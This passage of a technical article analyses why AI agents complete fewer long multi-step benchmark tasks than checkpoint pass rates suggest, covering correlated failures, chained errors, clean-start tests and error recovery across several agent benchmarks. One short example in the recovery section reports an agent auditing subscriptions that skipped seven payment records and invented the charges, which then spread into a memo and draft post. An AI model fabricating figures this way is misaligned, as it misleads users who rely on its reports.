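| Claude Opus 4.8, OSWorld 2.0 | 54.8% | 0.000009% | 20.6% | 94.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, OSWorld 2.0 | 77.9% | 0.12% | 41.7% | 96.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, legal, Artificial Analysis | 91.1% | 0.6% | 7.5% | 95.4% |
| Claude Fable 5, legal, Artificial Analysis | 93.6% | 2.6% | 14.2% | 96.5% |
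| GPT-6.2 Astra, legal, Vals AI | 94.6% | 4.7% | 16.3% | 96.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, legal, Vals AI | 96.3% | 12.6% | 27.1% | 97.7% |

For Argon, the published and required pass rates are 1.4 percentage points apart, but raising them to the 55th power gives completion rates more than twice as far apart. For Opus 4.8 on OSWorld 2.0, the two pass rates are almost 40 points apart.

The model greatly underestimates how often agents fail completely, as well as how often they succeed completely. GPT-5.5 had a partial score of 49.5% on OSWorld 2.0. If each task had 27 independent checkpoints of equal weight, about 95% of its task scores would lie between 30% and 70%, and it would score zero about once in a hundred million tasks. In XLANG Lab's analysis of agent behaviour, GPT-5.5 scored zero on 19% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 on 31%.

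Multiplication still explains why completion rates are lower than pass rates. An agent can't complete a task more often than it passes the hardest checkpoint in it, and each additional checkpoint that sometimes fails when the others pass lowers the chance further. The multiplication is exact, even if checkpoints aren't independent, when each factor is a conditional pass rate, meaning the chance of passing a checkpoint given that the agent has passed all the earlier ones. If every task had 27 checkpoints, Opus 4.8's conditional pass rates on OSWorld 2.0 would have a geometric mean of 94.3%. Its pooled rate is only 54.8% because it also counts checkpoints on tasks where the agent had already failed others, and checkpoints in the same task tend to pass or fail together, so the pooled rate can't be used as $p$.

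## Checkpoints that pass and fail together

Agents complete more tasks than the independent-checkpoint model predicts because their failures cluster in some tasks and leave others with none. Some tasks may be harder for the agent than others, which makes all their checkpoints more likely to fail. Or the checkpoints within a task may depend on each other, so that one failure causes more.

### Three structures with the same completion rate

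We can see how much it matters whether checkpoints pass and fail together by holding the completion rate fixed. Suppose every task has 27 equally weighted checkpoints and the agent completes 20.6% of tasks, as Claude Opus 4.8 did on OSWorld 2.0.

If the checkpoints are independent, each must pass 94.3% of the time, so the partial score is also 94.3%.

In a strict chain, the first failed checkpoint makes every later one fail. Let $q$ be the conditional pass rate, which is the same at every checkpoint. The agent passes checkpoint $k$ only if it gets through the first $k$ without a failure, which has probability $q^k$. It completes the task with probability $q^n$, as in the independent case. The partial score is the average of the pass rates at all $n$ positions:

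$$P = \frac{q + q^2 + \dots + q^n}{n} = \frac{q(1-q^n)}{n(1-q)}$$

The second form uses the standard sum of a geometric series. A completion rate of 20.6% again requires $q$ to be 94.3%, which gives a partial score of 0.749 / 1.535, or about 49%. The pass rate falls from 94% at the first checkpoint to 21% at the last.

At the other extreme, the checkpoints in a task either all pass or all fail. The partial score then equals the completion rate.

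| Structure | Completion rate | Partial score | Average on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent checkpoints | 20.6% | 94.3% | 93% |
| Strict chain | 20.6% | 48.8% | 36% |
| All or nothing | 20.6% | 20.6% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, observed | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |

The strict chain comes closest to the observed partial score, but it is six points too low. It is closer for Claude Opus 4.7 with batched calls, giving 47% compared with the published 48.9%. For MiniMax M3 it is too high, giving 29% instead of 22.3%.

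The chain fits the Legal Agent Benchmark badly. With 55 criteria and a completion rate of 27.1%, it predicts a partial score of 55%, but Gemini 4 Argon passed 96.3% of the criteria. The gap makes sense because a legal memo that leaves out one risk can still describe the others correctly.

### A mix of easy and hard tasks

Differences between tasks can produce similar numbers even if passing one checkpoint doesn't affect the next. Suppose each task has $n$ independent checkpoints and its own pass rate $p$. The partial score is then the average of $p$ over the tasks, and the completion rate is the average of $p^n$.

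To calculate these averages, we need to say how $p$ varies. A common choice for a quantity between 0 and 1 is the Beta distribution, a family of curves with two parameters, $a$ and $b$. It gives

$$P = \frac{a}{a+b} \qquad\qquad C = \prod_{k=0}^{n-1}\frac{a+k}{a+b+k}$$

With 27 checkpoints, a partial score of 54.8% and a completion rate of 20.6% give $a$ of about 0.37 and $b$ of about 0.30. Since both are below 1, the curve is U-shaped, and most tasks have checkpoint pass rates near 0% or 100%. Averaged over many attempts, the agent passes more than 90% of checkpoints on 31% of tasks and fewer than 10% on 22%.

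The parameters also give the correlation between any two checkpoints in the same task:

$$\text{correlation} = \frac{1}{a+b+1}$$

This correlation is 0 if the outcomes are independent and 1 if they are always the same. For Opus 4.8 it is about 0.6. The same calculation for Argon on the legal tasks, using its criteria pass rate as the partial score, gives only about 0.02. Even that small correlation raises the predicted completion rate from 12.6% to the observed 27.1%, because it applies to every pair among 55 criteria.

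Each factor in the product for $C$ is a conditional pass rate. For Opus 4.8, the first factor is 55%, the second is 82%, and the last is 99%. Passing one checkpoint doesn't help the agent pass the next, but the rate still rises because each pass is evidence that the agent is working on one of its easier tasks. The geometric mean of the factors is 94.3%, the same as the constant rate in the strict chain, so the two structures have the same completion rate.

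### Why two averages cannot reveal the cause

The Beta mix matches Opus 4.8's two scores exactly, but this isn't evidence for it, because with two adjustable parameters it can match almost any pair of scores. The strict chain has only one parameter and still comes within six points. A mixture of the two models could also match, as could a chain in which later checkpoints sometimes pass after an earlier one fails. The published averages rule out independent checkpoints and all-or-nothing tasks, but they don't show whether Opus 4.8's failures cluster because tasks differ in difficulty or because checkpoints depend on each other.

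Scores for individual tasks provide a little more information, and *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists them for Claude Opus 4.7 on 34 of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks. The model averaged 55.8% and completed seven tasks (20.6%). Opus 4.8's scores on the full benchmark are almost the same, by coincidence. The table compares the Opus 4.7 scores with each structure's predictions for 34 tasks, assuming 27 equal checkpoints and using the parameters worked out above. The chain column doesn't add up to 34 because of rounding.

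| Task score | Observed | Independent | Strict chain | Beta mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 7 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 5 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 7 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.8 to just below 1 | 5 | 27 | 2 | 7 |
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

If checkpoints passed independently, all 27 unfinished tasks would score above 0.8, but only five do. The chain model predicts too few of these near misses, and the Beta mix predicts too few scores in the middle. With so few tasks, neither model's error is large enough to reject it. Real tasks also have unequal weights and different numbers of checkpoints, which makes the comparison less precise.

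Both structures predict too few complete failures on the full benchmark. When fitted to Opus 4.7's scores with one call per step (49.1% and 13.9%), the chain predicts a score of zero on 7% of tasks and the Beta mix on 15%, but XLANG Lab found zeros on 31%. Some runs may fail for reasons largely unrelated to passing checkpoints one by one, such as saving the finished work in the wrong place.

### Results that could separate the explanations

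Results for individual checkpoints would help show whether checkpoints fail together because they form a chain or because tasks differ in difficulty, provided the benchmark also records which checkpoints depend on which. In a strict chain, no checkpoint passes after an earlier one has failed, and the pass rate falls steadily along the chain. If only task difficulty varies, passes after failures are common and the pass rate doesn't depend on position.

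*The Collaboration Tax* (2026) studies systems in which several language models work together. It divides the work into four stages and records which of them went wrong in each failed run. At least two stages went wrong in 67% of the failed runs, and all four did in 22%. The stage where the system combines its information never failed alone, while another stage was the only one to fail in 13.9% of the failed runs. Overall difficulty could explain why several stages tend to fail together, but the absence of isolated failures at the combining stage suggests that it depends on the others.

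Running every task twice would provide a different kind of evidence. If all tasks are equally hard strict chains, the two attempts are independent, and the agent would complete both on 0.206², or about 4%, of the tasks. In the Beta mix fitted to Opus 4.8, it would complete both on 17%, because it completes the same easy tasks each time.

A third possibility is that the runs differ rather than the tasks. An agent might choose a good approach at the start of one run and a bad one at the start of the next, and that choice affects every checkpoint in the run. If we draw a new value of $p$ for every run instead of every task, a single set of runs looks exactly like the Beta mix, and we can tell the two apart only by repeating the tasks.

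| Explanation | First checkpoint passes | Last checkpoint passes | Both of two runs complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict chain, equally hard tasks | 94% | 21% | 4% |
| Tasks differ in difficulty | 55% | 55% | 17% |
| Runs differ in quality | 55% | 55% | 4% |

No single column separates all three explanations, so a benchmark would need both kinds of result.

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends summarising repeated runs with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of variation in results that comes from differences between tasks rather than inconsistency across repeated runs of the same task. For completion, this share would be zero in the first and third rows of the table and about 0.76 in the second.

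*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses a related measure to compare configurations of an agent on the same task. It separates failures at an initial all-or-nothing hurdle from variation among the runs that clear it. The same separation could be useful on OSWorld 2.0, given its many zeros.

The repeated runs need to use the same setup. Ma and colleagues also ran Opus 4.7 on their 34 tasks with a new control program that splits the work into subtasks, starts each with a fresh context, has a separate instance of the model check the result, and lets the agent use typed commands. The model completed 12 tasks with this program, but only four of the seven it had completed before. It scored zero on two of the other three, and got full marks on a task where it had previously scored zero. These reversals could come from the new program or from chance, and one run with each setup isn't enough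 to tell.

### Twenty API subtasks in a row

In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) tested the independent prediction directly by giving agents the same subtasks separately and in sequence. The benchmark comes from Postman, which makes software for working with APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data. The agents send requests to simulated web services instead of operating a screen, but the comparison is still useful because it measures pass rates on separate subtasks, which the published OSWorld 2.0 averages don't provide.

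Each subtask starts with something broken. In one, a nightly download fails because an access token has expired. The error message shows where to get a new token, and the agent has to obtain the latest reading and report its value and reference number. A run must pass two checks. The first confirms that the required value came from the correct service response, and the second confirms that each field of the agent's final answer is correct.

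The researchers generated 13 simulated environments, which they call worlds. They built each world one subtask at a time, starting each new subtask from the state left by a successful run of the previous one. Eleven worlds have the full 20 subtasks. The researchers released the subtasks as 241 individual tasks and as 226 longer ones that start from the beginning of the world and ask for the result of a particular subtask. Some later subtasks need an identifier created by an earlier one, but the researchers deliberately kept such links sparse, so these sequences aren't strict chains.

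The researchers ran 19 models five times on every task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the individual subtasks. The longest sequences have 20 subtasks, so if subtasks were independent, it would complete $0.949^{20}$, or 35%, of those sequences. It completed 72.7%. That result comes from 11 worlds, and its 90% confidence interval runs from 45.5% to 90.9%, but the low end is still above the 35% that independence predicts.

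The pattern holds for the other models. For the pooled comparison, Wan and colleagues left out two worlds in which no model passed the 20-subtask sequence. With two subtasks, the predicted and observed completion rates were almost the same, at about 84%. With 20, the prediction was 41.4% and the observed rate was 74.4%. Averaging across models or across worlds of different difficulty couldn't have created this gap, because they calculated the predictions separately for each model and world.

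The researchers note that part of this gap comes from the grading. In a 20-subtask run, the grader checks only the final answer, the final state and the earlier results that later work depends on. An agent can therefore skip or mishandle some of the intermediate work and pass without satisfying all 20 sets of checks. The successful 20-subtask runs in the pooled comparison took a median of 14 tool calls, fewer than one per subtask.

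Selective grading could explain the whole gap without any correlation between subtasks if only about six of the 20 subtasks affected the grade in a typical world. Six independent subtasks with a 94.9% pass rate each would give a completion rate of 73%, which is what GPT-5.5 achieved. The number of subtasks that affect the grade may be higher, but without knowing it, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from correlation.

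Wan and colleagues' other explanation is that a model that handles the early parts of a world tends to handle the later parts too. Two of the nine worlds accounted for 169 of the 219 failures among the 855 runs in the pooled comparison. Only 4.2% of runs passed in one of these worlds and 17.9% in the other. In the remaining seven, length caused agents little trouble, as 92.5% of the 20-subtask runs passed, almost the same as the 92.9% average on individual subtasks.

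In nearly all the failures in those two worlds, the agent left the service in the correct state but submitted a final answer that the grader rejected, for example because a value was wrong or a field was missing. This looks more like one difficult requirement than 20 small risks adding up.

The repeated runs also show that difficulty varies widely across the benchmark's tasks. The strongest models passed about 88% of their runs. If every task had the same 88% chance of success, they would pass all five attempts on about 53% of tasks. The actual share was only 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points below their average pass rate, so each model got mostly the same result on a given task every time. GPT-5.4-mini was less consistent. It passed 68.5% of its runs and all five attempts on 42.2% of tasks, compared with the 15% expected if all tasks were equally hard. More than half of the tasks are individual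 subtasks, so these figures don't measure how checkpoints within a long task are related.

### Which way correlation pushes

Some researchers argue that correlated errors make long tasks harder to complete than the independent model predicts. This is the opposite of what happens in the chain and the Beta mix. The disagreement has a mathematical answer, at least for two steps. Let $A$ and $B$ be 1 if the first and second steps succeed and 0 if they fail. Then

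$$\Pr(A = 1 \text{ and } B = 1) = \Pr(A=1)\Pr(B=1) + \mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$$

The covariance is positive if the steps tend to succeed together and negative if one tends to succeed when the other fails. If each step's success rate stays the same, a positive correlation therefore raises the chance of completing both.

If a task has two steps that each succeed half the time, the agent could complete it anywhere from 0% to 50% of the time. The rate is 25% if the steps are independent and 50% if they always succeed or fail together. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, use the opposite case, in which the second step succeeds exactly when the first fails, so the agent never completes the task. They also found that errors at different steps were related in real runs by four models, so multiplying the step rates can be misleading.

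With three or more steps, the correlations between pairs don't determine whether all the steps succeed together more often than they would if they were independent. Suppose three steps each succeed half the time. All three succeed in 10% of runs, each pair succeeds without the third in 20%, and all three fail in 30%. Any two steps then succeed together in 30% of runs, more than the 25% expected under independence, but all three succeed in 10%, less than the expected 12.5%.

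A stronger condition does guarantee the result for tasks of any length. If passing the earlier checkpoints never makes the next one less likely to pass, the completion rate is at least the product of the separate pass rates. The strict chain and the Beta mix both meet this condition.

*Grounded Scaling* (Ding and Wang, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about unreliable websites and online services. In its model, all the steps in a session share a hidden state, such as whether a service is working well that day. If good sessions help every step, the completion rate can exceed the product of the steps' average success rates. It still falls towards zero as tasks get longer, unless there are some sessions in which every step is certain to succeed.

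Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) argue the contrary in *Beyond pass@1*. They tested ten open models on 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing, and concluded that success falls faster with task length than it would if errors were independent. They attributed this to positive correlation between errors and gave a derivation in an appendix.

The derivation assumes that each of $T$ steps fails with probability $\epsilon$ and that the covariance between any two failures is $\rho\epsilon^2$, where $\rho$ is positive. The number of failures in a run then has variance

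$$T\epsilon(1-\epsilon) + T(T-1)\rho\epsilon^2$$

This formula is correct, and it shows that correlation makes the number of failures more variable. From it, Khanal and colleagues conclude that

$$\Pr(\text{all succeed}) \le \exp\left(-\epsilon T - \frac{\rho\epsilon^2 T(T-1)}{2}\right)$$

This doesn't follow. If a single coin flip decides whether two steps both succeed or both fail, $T$ is 2, $\epsilon$ is 0.5 and $\rho$ is 1, so the supposed upper limit is $e^{-1.25}$, or 29%. The true probability that both succeed is 50%. The error grows with the number of steps. If ten steps all succeed together 90% of the time and all fail together otherwise, the agent completes 90% of its tasks, but the formula gives a limit of 0.6%.

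The mistake is to treat greater variability as a greater chance of failure. The average number of failures stays the same, so if some runs have many failures, others must have fewer, and in these examples more runs have none. For two steps, the correct calculation is

$$\Pr(\text{both succeed}) = 1 - 2\epsilon + \Pr(\text{both fail}) = (1-\epsilon)^2 + \rho\epsilon^2$$

The correlation term raises the probability of success. The paper also claims in its discussion that the chance of failing a task grows exponentially with its length when errors are correlated. This can't be right either, because the chance of at least one failure is never more than the sum of the separate chances, $\epsilon T$, whatever the correlation.

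Khanal and colleagues' measurements don't consistently show success falling faster than predicted as tasks get longer. They predict a model's success rate on long tasks by raising its rate on short tasks to the fourth power. They highlight Qwen3 30B, which passed 75.8% of short tasks but only 22.2% of long ones, below the predicted 33.0%. But when the same calculation is applied to all ten models in their results, eight did better than predicted on long tasks. Mistral 24B, for example, passed 62.6%, compared with a predicted 30%. An exponent of four already makes the prediction generous, since long tasks take a person at least six times as long as short ones. On medium tasks, where the prediction is the square of the short-task rate, six models did worse than predicted and four did better.

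Where models do fall short of the prediction, the reason is probably that individual steps are less reliable in longer tasks. Positive correlation is a poor explanation. In the same paper, GLM-4.5 Air stopped before completing the first subtask in 1% of short runs but 25% of very long ones. Khanal and colleagues interpret this as evidence of correlated errors. But no earlier subtask could have caused these failures, so the result shows that the first subtask is harder to complete in long tasks.

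A confused agent can stay confused, but the effect on task completion depends on which pass rates we hold fixed. Suppose the agent has a 94.3% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints, given that it passed all the earlier ones. It then completes 20.6% of its tasks whether or not an early failure makes all later checkpoints fail, because the first failure already makes the task incomplete. The later failures reduce only the partial score, from 94.3% if the checkpoints are independent to 48.8% if they form a strict chain.

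## Earlier mistakes that make later steps harder

That calculation kept the conditional pass rate at 94.3% at every checkpoint. In a real run the rate can fall, because the agent has to build on its own earlier work. If it has saved the wrong file or misread a policy, the next stage may become harder.

Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, separate three reasons why agents fail more often as tasks get longer. There may be more stages to pass, the stages may be harder, or the agent's earlier work may have made the later stages harder. A lower completion rate on longer tasks therefore doesn't, by itself, show that earlier work made later stages harder. The table illustrates each reason with invented pass rates for a four-stage task.

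| Why the longer task is harder | Pass rate at each stage | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|
| More stages | 80%, 80%, 80%, 80% | 41% |
| Harder stages | 70%, 70%, 70%, 70% | 24% |
| Stages made harder by earlier work | 80%, 60%, 60%, 60% | 17% |

An agent that completes 80% of one-stage tasks does much worse in all three rows, and the completion rate alone doesn't reveal the reason.

### Clean-start tests and the horizon residual

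Peng and colleagues propose isolating the third effect with clean-start tests. The tester divides a task into stages with their own pass conditions, then starts the agent on each stage with all the earlier work already done correctly. If the agent passes stage $i$ with probability $q_i$, the product of these rates is its predicted completion rate. The tester also runs the agent on the whole task and compares the two:

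$$C_{\text{pred}} = \prod_i q_i \qquad\qquad \Gamma = \ln\frac{C_{\text{pred}}}{C_{\text{obs}}}$$

Peng and colleagues call $\Gamma$ the horizon residual. It is zero if the full runs match the prediction, positive if they do worse and negative if they do better.

In their example, a coding agent has to make four independent repairs. It succeeds at each one 80% of the time from a clean start, so it should complete $0.8^4$, or 41%, of full runs. If it completes only 10%, the residual is ln(0.41/0.10), or about 1.41, and the predicted rate is about four times the actual rate.

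The residual can also be divided among the stages. Let $f_i$ be the agent's conditional pass rate at stage $i$ in a full run. The product of these rates is the observed completion rate, so

$$\Gamma = \sum_i \ln\frac{q_i}{f_i}$$

In the example, Peng and colleagues suppose that the four repairs contribute 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1. Those figures correspond to pass rates of about 65%, 49%, 44% and 72% in full runs, instead of 80%. The third repair has the largest shortfall, but the cause could be an edit the agent made during the first repair.

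Each $f_i$ counts only runs that have passed every earlier stage, so the residual leaves out any harm done by failed stages. It can detect work that passes its own check and still causes trouble later, such as a repair that works but leaves the code harder to change.

A positive residual can have several causes. The agent may have damaged the files, been distracted by a long history or lost track of the goal. To find out which, the tester has to change one of these and repeat both measurements. Peng and colleagues cite a software benchmark in which agents passed none of the 71 runs where they condensed their history partway through, compared with 8.9% of the others. Condensing the history may have caused the failures, or agents may have done it mostly in runs that were already going badly.

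### Assumptions and the problem near zero

The predicted rate depends on what the tester counts as a clean start. Suppose the third stage of an expense claim is filling in the form. The tester has to decide whether to give the agent a record of the first two stages, a summary of them or nothing. If the agent gets nothing, someone has to supply the account codes, so it doesn't have to remember or find them. If it gets a full record written by someone else, that record may be tidier than its own would have been.

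The end of one stage must also match the start of the next. An agent might put all its receipts in one document, while the clean start for the next stage has three documents. Both are acceptable, but the product then combines pass rates from two different versions of the task. Step budgets can also differ, since four separate tests may allow more steps in total than one full run. If an agent can retry a stage or return to an earlier one, multiplying the pass rates is no longer appropriate, and Peng and colleagues recommend simulating the possible paths instead.

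Correlation between stages can hide the effect of earlier mistakes. Suppose an agent attempting a four-stage task passes every stage in half of its runs and passes each stage 60% of the time in the other half. Its clean-start rate is 80%, which predicts 41% completion, but it would complete 56% of full runs. The residual would be about −0.32 even though no stage had become harder, so if earlier mistakes caused a loss of that size, the residual would return to zero.

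The residual becomes unreliable when either completion rate is close to zero. Peng and colleagues give an approximate formula for its variance, assuming independent tests:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\Gamma) \approx \sum_i \frac{1-q_i}{n_i\,q_i} + \frac{1-C_{\text{obs}}}{n_0\,C_{\text{obs}}}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of clean-start tests of stage $i$ and $n_0$ is the number of full runs. With 50 tests per stage and 50 full runs, the residual in the four-repair example has a standard error of 0.45. Its 95% interval is about 0.5 to 2.3, so the prediction could be too high by a factor of 1.7 to 10. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the full runs, of which only five succeeded.

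With 27 stages at 80% each, the predicted completion rate is 0.24%. Even if full runs were no harder than the stage pass rates imply, an agent would have a 78% chance of completing none of 100 runs. Zero completions would therefore be weak evidence of accumulated damage, and the residual would be infinite. This is a serious problem for computer-use benchmarks with many checkpoints per task. Grouping the checkpoints into a few larger stages would help only if the agent passed those stages often enough.

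### Fixing bugs in code the agent has already changed

Peng and colleagues compared nine studies with their proposal and found that none had carried it out in full. Two of the closest studies concern software repositories, where researchers can restore an earlier version of the code exactly and rerun its tests.

*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 chains of real bugs, nearly all three bugs long, from 54 Python projects. The bugs in a chain affect overlapping code, and the agent has to fix them in their historical order. It started each bug either from code with the original developers' fixes for all the earlier bugs or from the code it had changed itself. It had no memory of the earlier conversation in either condition, so the main difference was the state of the code.

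Averaged across seven models and three ways of managing context, agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started from a correct state and 36.5% when they started from the state their own earlier work had left. The table gives the averages by the bug's position in the chain for the three-bug chains. The last row gives the share of all 100 chains in which the agent fixed every bug.

| | Correct starting state | Agent's own earlier work |
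|---|---|---|
| First bug | 55% | 56% |
| Second bug | 63% | 35% |
| Third bug | 65% | 22% |
| Whole chain | 20.0% | 17.0% |

The later bugs were slightly easier than the first when agents started from a correct state, so harder bugs don't explain the decline in the right-hand column. Yet the whole-chain rate fell by only three points. Working from their own earlier code mostly hurt agents in chains they would have failed anyway.

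Jin and colleagues didn't calculate a horizon residual, but these results allow a rough estimate. When an agent attempts each bug separately from a correct state, it gets credit for a chain if it fixes every bug in that chain. The share of chains credited this way estimates the product of the clean-start rates, so the predicted whole-chain rate is 20.0%, compared with an observed rate of 17.0%. The residual is about 0.16, far below the 1.41 in the invented example. The effect is small but fairly consistent, since the observed rate is below the predicted rate in 17 of the 21 combinations of model and context method and above it in two.

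The gap between the bug rate and the whole-chain rate shrank from 39 points to about 20. Mistakes carried forward can therefore narrow the gap between partial and complete success, as in a strict chain. In sequential work, about three quarters of the runs that fixed the third bug had also fixed the first two.

In the simplest context setting, the researchers counted 663 failures on second and third bugs. In 318 of them, the same agent had fixed the bug when it started from a correct state. Chance could account for some of these, since an agent that fixes a bug 60% of the time may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

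Where Jin and colleagues could trace a failure to an earlier edit, the agent had usually changed too little. In MONAI, a library for medical imaging, the original fix touched five files, but the agent edited only the two mentioned in the bug report. It later made the right change for another bug but still failed a test that relied on the missing edits. Some of these failures may be due to flaws in the benchmark, since the researchers acknowledge that later tests sometimes require changes that nobody could have inferred from the earlier bug reports.

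The chains are also unrepresentative because Jin and colleagues kept only those in which a test model had fixed more than half of the bugs when starting from a correct state. This removed chains with several very hard bugs but left many with one very hard bug. An agent that can't fix that bug will fail the chain even when it starts on that bug from a correct state.

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a larger drop on bigger pieces of work. The benchmark divides the development of seven software projects into 98 milestones, each a coherent set of new features or changes. Agents scored more than 80% when they attempted each milestone separately, starting from correct code. When they had to keep building on their own code, the best score was 38.03%, from Claude Opus 4.6. On the scikit-learn project, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%.

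These are partial scores, so multiplying them wouldn't predict the completion rate. Each score combines recall (the share of newly required tests the agent makes pass) with precision, which falls when the agent breaks tests that used to pass. An average milestone has about 17 new tests and more than 6,000 old ones. An agent that passed all 17 but broke 50 old tests would have a precision of 26% and a score of 42%, despite breaking fewer than 1% of the old tests.

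This kind of damage seems to cause most of the loss. As the projects went on, the stronger agents kept adding required features at a nearly steady rate, while their precision levelled off. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest rate of fully completed milestones in continuous work, at 13.37%, and most of those milestones came early or depended on little previous work.

### Errors in the visible history

A language model also works from a record of its earlier actions, and errors in that record could affect it even if the files are sound. Sinha and colleagues tested this with their running-total task. They replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones, controlled the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy on the hundredth turn. An answer counted as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so carrying a bad total forward couldn't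 explain a decline in accuracy.

Smaller models were less accurate on turn 100 than on turn 1 even with a correct history, so length alone reduced their accuracy. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after a correct history. All of these models, including the largest, did worse as the share of earlier errors rose. A likely explanation is that language models learn to continue patterns in the text they receive, including patterns of mistakes.

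The effect disappeared in versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. In models without reasoning, removing the old answers from the history reduced the effect, but asking the models to check their work didn't fully eliminate it. Current computer-use agents generally reason before acting, so the effect may not apply to them. The bug-fixing experiment suggests that the history matters less than the state of the files. When Jin and colleagues let agents keep their conversation from one bug to the next, the average rate was almost unchanged at 36.9%.

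### Restarting computer-use agents after a mistake

Researchers should be able to start agents at each stage of some computer-use tasks from a state free of earlier mistakes. OSWorld 2.0 already loads a prepared record into its simulated websites, and its designers could prepare one from the middle of a task. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a related experiment in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, starting computer-use agents from a state containing a mistake.

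The researchers collected 619 failed runs by six models on 184 tasks, most of which involve several applications. In each run, annotators found the first decisive mistake that the agent didn't undo and repaired any unrelated slips before it. The researchers replayed the run up to a chosen number of steps after that mistake, then let the same model continue. They counted the run as a recovery only if the model then met every requirement of the task.

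| Steps since the mistake | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 26% | 25% | 21% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29% | 26% | 22% | 19% | 18% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 17% | 13% | 10% | 9% | 6% | 0% |

GPT-5.5 completed 85.0% of tasks from the beginning but recovered from only 21.7% of the states that followed a mistake. This comparison exaggerates the harm done by the mistakes, because the states come from tasks that GPT-5.5 had already failed, which are probably harder for it than the rest. A fairer test would also start the agent just before each mistake and measure how often it finished the task.

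The decline with distance is more informative, though the numbers are small, with GPT-5.5 contributing only 69 states across all six columns. The agents could see only their 20 most recent screenshots, so after 25 steps the mistake was no longer in view. They had also had more time to build on it.

One agent, assigned to audit a user's subscriptions, skipped seven payment records at step 14 and invented the charges. Fifty steps later, the false figures were in both a saved memo and a draft post. Correcting the post on the screen would have left the memo wrong, and the agent could find the true figures only by returning to the payment records.

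When the mistake was in a different application from the one on the screen, agents returned to it in 33% of runs. Telling them where the mistake was raised this to 93%, but they recovered in only about one in ten of the runs where they returned. They never recovered in these cases without returning to the mistake, but repairing it was hard too. Even the three strongest models recovered in only 37% of all their runs when told the location, up from 18% without help.

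Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, tried restoring an earlier state instead. They took tasks from the original OSWorld that the agent EvoCUA-32B had failed and let it resume from various earlier points, including one step before its first mistake. For the same number of attempts, resuming partway through produced more successes than starting again, especially when the agent had only a few, so the early part of a failed run can be worth keeping.

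### How repair changes the completion rate

Under the formula $p^n$, every mistake is permanent. In an appendix to their study of failed runs, Wang and colleagues describe a simple model in which a run is clean, contains a mistake that the agent can still repair, or has failed permanently. At each step, a clean run acquires a mistake with probability $e$. A run with a repairable mistake returns to clean with probability $r$, fails permanently with probability $d$, and otherwise stays as it is.

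If $c_t$ is the probability that the run is clean after step $t$ and $m_t$ the probability that it contains a repairable mistake, then

$$c_{t+1} = (1-e)\,c_t + r\,m_t$$

$$m_{t+1} = e\,c_t + (1-r-d)\,m_t$$

Wang and colleagues use an error rate of 3% and a 5% chance per step that a mistake becomes permanent. With a repair rate of 25%, the run has a 97% chance of being clean after one step. After two steps, the chance is $0.97^2 + 0.25 \times 0.03$, or 94.8%, compared with 94.1% without repair. The difference grows with the length of the run. The table shows the outcome after 100 steps.

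| Chance of repair per step | Mistakes eventually repaired in a long run | Clean at the end | Repairable mistake at the end | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 5% | 6% | 89% |
| 5% | 50% | 23% | 8% | 69% |
| 10% | 67% | 36% | 8% | 56% |
| 25% | 83% | 58% | 6% | 36% |
| 50% | 91% | 73% | 4% | 23% |

If a run completes the task only when no mistakes remain at the end, a repair rate of 25% raises completion from 5% to 58% with the error rate still at 3% per step. Without repair, the agent would have to cut its error rate to about 0.5% per step to reach the same completion rate. Some mistakes remain at the end because they happened too late for the agent to repair them.

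The completion rate also depends on the chance that a mistake becomes permanent. If every mistake stayed repairable, the agent would finish with no unrepaired mistakes about 89% of the time, whether the run lasted 100 steps or 1,000. In this model, the completion rate falls towards zero as runs get longer only if some mistakes are permanent or the agent never repairs any mistakes.

These rates are illustrative, and $r$ may not be constant, since agents in the experiment by Hu and colleagues recovered less often as more steps passed. The model also gives every mistake the same chance of repair. In the 95 failed multi-agent runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the fault usually occurred early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run. Their annotating model classified 35 runs as ones where restoring the agent's state to just before the fault would have been enough. In 56 others, the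 problem was in the plan, the instructions or the stopping rule, so the agent would probably have repeated the fault.

There is some direct evidence that better error recovery raises completion. When Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on examples of successful recovery, its completion rate on their 184 tasks rose from 9.2% to 24.5%. Training on a similar amount of error-free work raised completion only to 13.8% and left the recovery rate unchanged at 0.35%.

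Attempts to repair a mistake can also do harm. Bang and colleagues added a separate recovery procedure to four agents on OSWorld. The completion rate rose from 70.3% to 71.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but fell from 54.9% to 51.6% for EvoCUA-32B, which rarely restored the state it was aiming for. With only two runs of each setup, differences this small could be due to chance. A repair could plausibly do harm when the screen looks restored but a hidden setting or file has changed, because the agent then continues as though the repair had worked.

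### Passing a checkpoint and then undoing it

An agent can also damage work that was already correct. In the expense claim, it might attach the right receipt, then replace it with an older version by rerunning the program that builds its documents. The checkpoint would pass at step 300 but fail when the agent stops at step 493.

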